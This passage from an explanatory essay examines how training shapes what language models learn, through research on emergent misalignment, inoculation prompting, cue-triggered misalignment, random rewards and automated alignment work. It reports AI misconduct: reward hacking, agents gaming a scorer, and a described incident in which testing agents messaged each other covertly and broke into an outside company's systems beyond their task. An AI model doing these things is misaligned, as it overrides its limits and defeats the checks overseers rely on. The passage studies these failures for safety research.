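The mazes are a poor guide to which goal a language model will learn. The agents in them began with random weights and saw only coloured pixels, so it is not surprising that a quirk in how colours were stored could determine what they pursued. A language model has already learned many human concepts from text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can describe the intended goal to it in words, both of which could make that goal easier to learn. But learning from text is also an earlier stage of training, and the effects of earlier stages persisted in Brown and Young's mazes.

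The maze agents also had no knowledge of their training process, including what a reward was, so these experiments can't show whether a system that understands reward will come to seek it.

The methods are also hard to apply to frontier models. Regret is difficult to estimate because nobody can calculate the best possible answer to an open-ended request, and developers can't train a frontier model 512 times to look for rare preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a different seed.

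## Fine-tuning experiments in which language models learn more than the objective asks

When developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations, the loss measures how much probability the model gives to the example responses after the example prompts. Training can also change the model's answers to other prompts, which the loss doesn't measure, because the same weights produce all its answers.

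### Insecure code and what came with it

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the responses did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow fault worsens behaviour in many other settings. The same data has this effect on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The broadly misaligned models in the original study scored only 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

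How often a model learns more than the objective asks depends heavily on the data and the training method. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 120 billion weights on about 18,000 conversations that contained risky medical, financial and sporting advice. Without any safeguard, the model gave misaligned answers to 49 per cent of new questions of the same kind, and its average rate on six tests of other behaviour was 41 per cent. A version of the model tested before this stage had scored 0 and 2 per cent. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice, both rates rose almost to the maximum.

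Fine-tuning alone does not cause broad misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on control data that closely resembled the faulty data but lacked the fault, and found no broad misalignment. The effect of insecure code also depended on the reason given for requesting it. In one of Betley's comparisons, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the original tests again found no broad misalignment.

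Tan and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with harmless data. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions, which did not happen when they trained it on popular tastes. The data contained no evil examples for the model to generalise from. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats such data as a sign of malice, and that training therefore shifts it away from its earlier helpful character.

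A two-weight example shows why this is compatible with minimizing the loss. Let g be the strength of a malicious tendency that applies everywhere, and c the strength of one that applies only to programming. On a programming request the two add up, and the target for their sum is 1, so the loss is ½(g + c − 1)². As in the tomato network, gradient descent raises both weights equally, so if they start at zero, they end at g = c = 0.5. Only g matters outside programming, so the model becomes half as malicious there as in its code, even though the loss measures only its behavior on programming requests.

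Earlier training can increase the general tendency's share further. Suppose pre-training has left the model with a well-developed general representation of a malicious character, so that each unit of g has three times the effect of a unit of c. The loss becomes ½(3g + c − 1)², and gradient descent from zero stops at g = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The general tendency now supplies 0.9 of the required total. A real model is not linear, but the example shows how gradient descent can produce a mostly broad change even when a narrow one would fit the data equally well.

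The same preference can also help developers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's partly wrong labels, corrected some of the mistakes. This was probably because the intended concept was already familiar to the strong model and simpler to learn than the weak model's errors. But the strong model also copied some of the errors, and it is most likely to copy those that follow a simple pattern.

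### The same responses after a different prompt

If an innocent reason in the request can prevent emergent misalignment, developers may be able to add one deliberately. Two research groups published this idea in October 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. The developer edits the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the added instruction when the model is deployed.

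In a harmless first case, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both, and did so in ordinary conversation too. They trained two other models on the same answers but added an instruction to the training prompts. The model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" answered ordinary questions in English, still often in capitals. The one trained with an instruction to use capitals learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

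They then tried it on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. This is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that any change of prompt between training and use would have been enough.

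Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on training data that taught something useful as well as something unwanted. In one experiment, they trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by returning the expected answer without solving the problem. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though none of the training examples solved the problem they were written for. It had presumably learned from those examples to follow instructions and write valid code.

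The method also reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), abusive language, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But in the sycophancy experiment, changing one word of the instruction from "Behave" to "Respond" made the method much less effective.

### How much carries over

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of the effect. Suppose that one can score a trait, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 100. Let T₀ be the untrained model's score in ordinary use, Tₛ its score with the inoculation prompt, and T* the score that training rewards. If training succeeds fully, it raises the trait from Tₛ to T* when the prompt is present. A share k of this change carries over to ordinary use, where the final score is

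T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

The more strongly the prompt brings out a trait before training, the less remains to be learned. Take T₀ = 10, T* = 80 and k = 0.9:

| Score with the prompt, before training | Change during training | Change carried over | Final score in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +50 | +45 | 55 |
| 70 | +10 | +9 | 19 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 85 | −5 | −4.5 | 5.5 |

Training without an inoculation prompt would raise the score to 80. In the last row, the prompt brings out more sycophancy than the data contain, so training lowers it.

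The formula applies to wanted traits too. Suppose the data also teach playfulness, with T₀ = 20 and T* = 70. If the inoculation prompt leaves playfulness at 20, training adds 50 points, of which 45 carry over, and the model ends at 65. If the prompt raises playfulness to 60, training adds only 10 points, of which 9 carry over, and the model ends at 29. A good inoculation prompt therefore has to raise the unwanted trait without raising the wanted one.

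Wichers and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 mini. The model still learned almost all the intended playfulness when they inoculated against brevity. Inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. They estimated k from 32 combinations of traits, prompts and data, and found it consistently close to 1, or slightly lower for large changes.

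The formula also suggests that a developer can choose a prompt by measuring Tₛ, which requires no training. In four settings, how strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for one model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because no prompt could make it cheat before training.

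The model assumes that training fully reaches its target and that k is the same for every trait, which can only be roughly true. To use inoculation, developers must know which behaviour they want to prevent. In early tests, longer training made inoculation less effective in two of the four settings. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

### Behaviour that waits for a cue

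In the formula, training raises the trait to T* whenever the inoculation prompt is present, so nothing removes the behaviour from that context. Dubiński and colleagues examined whether the behaviour also appears in similar contexts after three common remedies: mixing the faulty data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each remedy could make a model look well behaved on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the questions included features resembling the faulty training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

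Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1 per cent. When the prompt included a cue that resembled a programming task, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. With the cue, GPT-4o's rate was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

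The link does not have to involve programming. In another dataset, recipes were harmful if they contained fish and normal otherwise. Models trained on it gave no misaligned answers to general questions but gave some to questions about fishing or the sea. When a fifth of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three such questions between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of the time.

The two-weight example explains this pattern. Good conversations outside programming add a term to the loss that penalises the general tendency, such as ½g². The combined loss reaches zero only at g = 0 and c = 1, which makes the model harmless in conversation and fully malicious in code. If the good data come afterwards instead, training starts from g = c = 0.5 and lowers g to 0, but leaves c at 0.5. Either way, the good data correct the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but not near programming,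 where it would need good examples too.

GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the data, which had seemed safe, also showed significant misalignment when the test questions resembled the training prompts. After inoculation, innocent instructions could bring back the behaviour if they were similar in form to the inoculation prompt, and so could some instructions with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on data that included written reasoning, tended to weaken the effect but did not remove it.

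All three remedies often eliminated misalignment when there was no cue, and reduced it when there was one. But a low misalignment score on standard questions is weak evidence that a model will behave well in contexts that resemble its bad training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tried using an invented token to mark more clearly when a model may misbehave. Before fine-tuning, they trained their model on documents describing a special mode, named by the token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with prompts that placed it in that mode. Without the token, it gave misaligned answers to 21 per cent of questions like those in training, compared with 49 per cent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The average on the other six tests fell from 41 to 17 per cent.

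The boundary was imperfect, however, because ordinary words with a related meaning, such as "sandbox", raised the first rate from 21 to between 38 and 51 per cent. Adding more documents did not reliably lower the rates, which were lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. The settings that worked for the 120-billion-weight model worked less well for a smaller and a larger model in the same family. Standard inoculation prompting did better at preventing risky advice and about as well on the other tests.

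### When misbehaviour begins

O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded models for giving risky advice and following precise formatting instructions at the same time. Instruction-following improved steadily and similarly with every seed, but misbehaviour began at widely different points in training, so an average curve hid how much the runs differed.

Part of the difference may come from how often the model is rewarded early in training. In the simple update rule for an agent that goes left or right, a rewarded action becomes more likely only after the agent has tried it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice with probability 0.001 and receives a reward of 1 when it does. It needs 1,000 attempts on average to get its first reward, but a tenth of runs need about 100 or fewer and another tenth need more than 2,300. At a learning rate of 1, the first reward multiplies the odds of repeating the behaviour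 by about 2.7, so the next reward usually comes sooner. Early chance therefore strongly affects when the behaviour becomes common. A model that already follows many of the formatting instructions gets some reward from the beginning and improves more evenly.

This would not be chaos, because different seeds keep adding new random differences between the runs. If every run eventually reaches a similar rate, the seed has changed only the timing.

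The seed sometimes changed the outcome as well. When training rewarded only risky advice, the special-mode method worked with every seed if its documents covered three kinds of misbehaviour. Each narrower set of documents failed to contain the misbehaviour with at least one seed, and so did inoculation prompting. A developer who tried a method with one seed and saw it work could therefore overestimate its reliability.

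Harris and colleagues found a similar split when they tried to control sycophancy. A model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for catching a mistake and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly agreeing, so agreeing sometimes earned more. Harris and colleagues included in each training prompt a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, which no training prompt had done.

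Models trained with a description accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without one. Descriptions assigned at random had no benefit. The model learned to use the description with six of nine random seeds, but remained about as sycophantic as before with the other three. Including the description in the prompt made the intended behaviour learnable under a flawed reward, but whether the model learned it still depended on the random seed.

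### Random rewards

In emergent misalignment, a model learns something unwanted from an informative objective. Some models also improve when the objective carries no information about the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, describes the best-known case. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model specialised in mathematics, random rewards regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards depended on correctness.

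The same treatment barely helped Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

In a simple calculation, random rewards have no effect on average. In the left-or-right example, the agent goes right with probability p. A step right has gradient 1 − p and a step left has gradient −p, so if both earn the same reward on average, the expected change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, although individual updates still move the policy.

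One proposed explanation is clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far training can change the probability of an output in one round. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent either way. For an output with probability 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then limit only decreases in that probability, so random rewards tend to reinforce what the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which may help it solve the problems.

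Others think the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports signs of memorisation in Qwen models but none in the Llama and OLMo models it covers.

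Memorisation may not fully explain why uninformative rewards improve performance. A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that stronger models in general benefit from these rewards, including some outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never reasoned in code before or after training. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

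*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model by training two versions of a model on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. One version changed more than the other. The results also depended strongly on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens, it mattered whether they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any real improvement must draw on what the model already knew and what the prompt brought out.

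A developer who saw only the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 could mistakenly credit the reward with an improvement, most of which random rewards would also have produced. The results on the new arithmetic problems are better evidence that the objective controls what the model learns, because there the quality of the reward made the expected difference.

### Ten failures and automated researchers

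The strongest evidence for control in this area comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a large attempt to correct ten known faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

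For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for better ways to train a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw its scores before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data. Most methods trained the small model on a selection of its own outputs.

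Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure. For each test, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

If the original model scores 0.40, the trained model 0.85 and a perfect one 1, the trained model's share of the possible improvement is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. They combined the shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root of the product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method scored 0 if it failed to improve any one of the tests. A method also failed if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

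Scores improved for all ten failures. The agents could have found methods that suited only the tests they were optimising, so Chen and colleagues hid another test for each failure from them. The top-ranked method improved on the original model in all ten hidden tests. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

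Anthropic, which did the work, reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception. Four runs on sycophancy that tested parts of the system closed between 17 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, whose best idea for deception closed 20 per cent of the gap. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The hidden tests are more relevant than this comparison to whether the training objective controls what a network learns.

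A larger model also improved in a separate trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought its score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The examples don't account for the whole score, because the early version had already received some, but not most, of its alignment training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also used automated fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

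These results are strong evidence that developers have some control over training outcomes. They specified ten behaviours, and in each case training moved the model in the intended direction, including on tests not used in the search for training methods. The methods were selected using feedback on their results, so nobody needed to predict their effects.

Feedback can improve only what someone measures. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so a variety of tests was essential. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a particular cue appeared. More varied tests would catch such a fault only if one of them included the cue. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the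 same model to try for a higher score by chance, though no reported method came from cheating.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects more broadly that much of alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, and that automated work on these could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that have established tests, so their success is weak evidence about failures that lack such tests.

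### What developers can steer

Many of these experiments change one thing at a time, which separates the effect of the objective from other influences on training. Inoculation prompting changes only the prompt and keeps the target responses the same, yet a different habit carries over to ordinary use. With random rewards, one model improves on a test and another does not. In the special-mode experiment, what a model read before fine-tuning changed what it learned from the same risky advice. The objective alone therefore does not determine what a language model learns, just as a correct reward did not determine which goal the game-playing agents pursued.

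The training objective still strongly influences what a model learns. Chen and colleagues restricted the agents' choice of objective in one test and their choice of data in another, and concluded that the objective was what mattered. On new arithmetic problems, correct and reversed rewards had opposite effects. In the trial with Opus 4.8, however, an agent that could change only the data still brought the model close to its target.

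Developers can control what a model learns through their choice of data, prompts and earlier training, as well as the objective. They can sometimes predict the effect before training, as with the scores that identify good inoculation prompts. They have much less control over behaviour that nobody has thought to test, and a single run can mislead even when the behaviour is tested. Training with several random seeds and testing each model in contexts that resemble the worst of the training data would reveal more of these cases than improving the average score on standard questions.

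## Failures of large models in testing and use

Most evidence about the largest models comes from observing a single trained model. When such a model does something its developers didn't want, it may have learned the wrong goal from a sound objective, or learned what a badly written objective rewarded. It may also be inconsistent and do something different on the next attempt.

### Giving one model the same task many times

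Repeating a task reveals how consistent a model's mistakes are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this method to divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it is large when the model keeps making the same mistake. Variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. The team calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

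A model's answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the option it picks and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks A in 40 per cent of attempts and B in the rest has an average answer of (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72, and its variance is 0.48.

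| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Two of these models are right 40 per cent of the time, but the one that spreads its mistakes over three options has the higher error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a version of this measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found similar patterns with squared distances.

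Bias can come from the training objective and from the model's departure from that objective. Suppose the intended behaviour has a value of 0 on some scale, the objective favours a value of 3, and the model averages 4. The objective then accounts for 3 units of the bias, and the model's departure from it accounts for 1. Repeating the task measures only the total of 4, so separating the two parts requires knowing what the objective rewarded. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives behind their own tasks were sound.

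### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate.

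But when the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone is probably not the cause. When a model reasons for unusually long without being told to, its reasoning may already have gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser descending a bowl-shaped loss. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where the bottom was before they learned to reach it reliably.

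Averaging several answers reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. For the model in the table that spreads its mistakes over three options, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.13. An agent can rarely do this in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They base this partly on a general argument that dynamical systems rarely act as optimisers. They still expect models to pursue badly chosen goals that developers did train for, and recommend more research on that problem.

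### A dispute about the measure

The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever failed.

The last row of the table has a similar problem. That model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.90. If a model makes the same mistake in a fraction q of its attempts and is otherwise right, its bias² is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q, which rises as the mistake becomes rarer.

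This flaw does not explain the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took longer. By this formula, lower accuracy should have reduced their error-incoherence, but it rose. The comparison within each question also held accuracy roughly constant.

The critique's argument about size is stronger. It cites another model family, Gemma 3, in which error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that more capable systems made less consistent errors in two of three settings. But neither of those two settings measured the errors of a working language model. One was the experiment with the imitated optimiser, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence.

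The team did accept that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. It renamed the measure, originally just "incoherence", and toned down its blog post.

The critique also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its hidden goal, since a model that answers every test question correctly makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

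### Variation between answers and variation between training runs

In classical statistics, the variance in this formula comes from retraining a model with different data or a different seed. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling of its output. Their results therefore describe how one set of weights behaves and can't show whether training is chaotic.

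Results can vary between training runs even when each trained model is consistent from one attempt to the next, and vice versa. Each of the 100 BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned gives the same label every time it receives the same sentence pair, so each would have an error-incoherence of 0. Yet their accuracy on swapped sentences depended heavily on the seed. Conversely, if every training run produced a model that picked A in 40 per cent of attempts and B in the rest, training would be perfectly repeatable, but each model's answers would still vary between attempts.

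### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

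The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and return a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

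Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents soon worked out the proof strings by cheating, but they kept going because they had read about the test and expected the scorer to reject strings obtained by the wrong route. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report emphasises a search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

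OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that checked how an agent had obtained its string, so the attack did not help the agents.

### Noise, a bad objective or a wrong goal

Noise is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole. The agents divided up the work and pursued it for days. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. If staying out was the right choice and each agent counts as one attempt, the formula 1 − q gives an error-incoherence of about 0.1.

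But that figure depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, from several models. If 700 out of 20,000 took part, the same formula gives 0.97, and the attack looks like almost pure noise. The agents were also not independent, because one message could sway hundreds of them. The measure is much better suited to a fixed question with a known answer than to an event like this.

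A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another stopped because the task didn't cover breaking into an outside company's systems, but continued when a different agent told it to go ahead.

The evidence that the objective was badly written comes from training. OpenAI checked its training records to see how the objective had scored the unwanted behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It went outside its permitted tools to do so and earned a reward for that too. Cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model.

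The simple update rule for an agent that goes left or right predicts this. If a task is impossible by honest means, only a successful workaround earns a reward, so training never strengthens honest attempts. Training on such tasks therefore teaches an agent to look for workarounds. The objective shapes the agent's behaviour effectively, but in a direction nobody wanted.

Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not seek reward by default, but his argument allows for habits that earlier rewards have strengthened. The incident also appears to count against this argument, because the agents reasoned at length about how to satisfy a scorer. METR found that when they considered altering the records of their own actions, they always gave fooling the automatic scorer as their reason, never fooling people. However, cheating had already earned rewards in training, so this behavior could be one of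 the habits Turner's argument allows for.

A bad objective explains only part of this behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is odd for an agent that pursues only its own score, although many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a by-product of training in which agents cooperate through an official tool. The agents carried the cooperation they had correctly learned there into a setting where it was wrong. That resembles goal misgeneralization, although OpenAI found that later training also rewarded the improvised communication.

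The agents were just as inconsistent in respecting limits. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and joined anyway. Training had not made them reliably keep to a limit they could describe. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. A single rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, as with the fine-tuned models that misbehaved only after a cue.

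The account of training comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose. METR had to rely heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. It warns that the copies' summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

### The Astra delay and other cases

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the incident OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards because of the incident and, separately, because of what Astra can do. Neither reason is a finding about how Astra behaves, so the delay isn't evidence of whether training taught Astra to respect limits.

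A test can show that a model overstepped its authorised scope without showing why. Training may have rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model completed them. The reward may instead have been sound, but the training tasks rarely included situations where the model had to respect a limit. Or the model may usually behave well and occasionally lapse at random. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often the model overstepped, whether it did so in the same situations each time, and how similar actions were scored in training.

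Other companies have had incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

These companies trained their models separately, so the resemblance between the failures is some evidence against blaming a single unlucky random seed. It suggests a shared cause, perhaps the practice of rewarding completed tasks. But the models also share much of their training text and many methods, which could also explain the resemblance. And a list of incidents includes only failures that somebody noticed and made public, not the runs in which a model had the same opportunity to misbehave and behaved well.

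### What one training run can reveal

Suppose a model oversteps its limits, and there are two possible explanations. The first is that the training objective causes this in every run. The second is that the outcome depends on the random seed, and half of all runs produce such a model. One such model is only twice as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Thousands more records from the same model would not change that ratio, because they all come from one training run. If five separately trained models all overstepped their limits, the ratio would be 32 to 1. If one of the five did not, the first explanation would be wrong.

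Even a difference between seeds would not prove that training was chaotic. Only twin runs could show that.

OpenAI's records of rising misbehaviour are more informative than the attack alone because they follow the behaviour through training. But they come from individual runs, and when O'Brien and colleagues rewarded risky advice, misbehaviour began at very different times with different seeds. The shape of the curve from a single run may therefore be partly due to chance.

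Observing a model can show that a failure is possible, and with enough repeated attempts, researchers can measure how often that model fails in a given setting. Outsiders can't measure that rate for the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI withdrew it after the incident and METR could not run it. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

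Repeating all of a large model's training would be extremely expensive, but a developer could repeat only the reinforcement learning, starting from the same pre-trained weights. Several runs with the original reward and different seeds would show how much the seed matters. A second group of runs could use the rewards OpenAI is developing for agents that recognise a broken task and stop. If agents in the second group stayed within their limits on unfamiliar tasks while those in the first did not, the original reward would be the likely cause of the first group's behaviour.

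## The argument that complex systems resist control

Repeating a large model's training is so expensive that some researchers reason by analogy instead. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, compared deep neural networks with cities, markets and ecosystems, which often respond badly to attempts to control them. He credits Dan Hendrycks, who had been a doctoral student in his research group, as an early proponent of this view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

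1. A deep neural network is a complex adaptive system, which means that it has many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another.
2. Complex adaptive systems have feedback loops, and their overall behaviour is hard to trace to individual parts.
3. For these reasons, direct attempts to control such systems often misfire, and the systems can come to pursue goals that nobody stated.
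4. A well-chosen objective is therefore not enough to secure a network's behaviour, even with standard engineering methods such as backup components.

Steinhardt gives many examples of attempts at control that go wrong. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, and the extra room attracts drivers until traffic is worse than before. A park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator also eats native species. A central bank cuts interest rates to encourage growth, and investors take bigger risks until a bubble bursts.

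One of Steinhardt's examples of an unstated goal comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. For parts of it, people took fewer precautions when case numbers fell and more when they rose. Society behaved as if its goal were for each patient to infect about one other person, although nobody had chosen that goal, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. Steinhardt thinks self-preservation and growth are especially common unstated goals, because most organisations act to preserve themselves and expand.

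### Whether a network in training is a complex system

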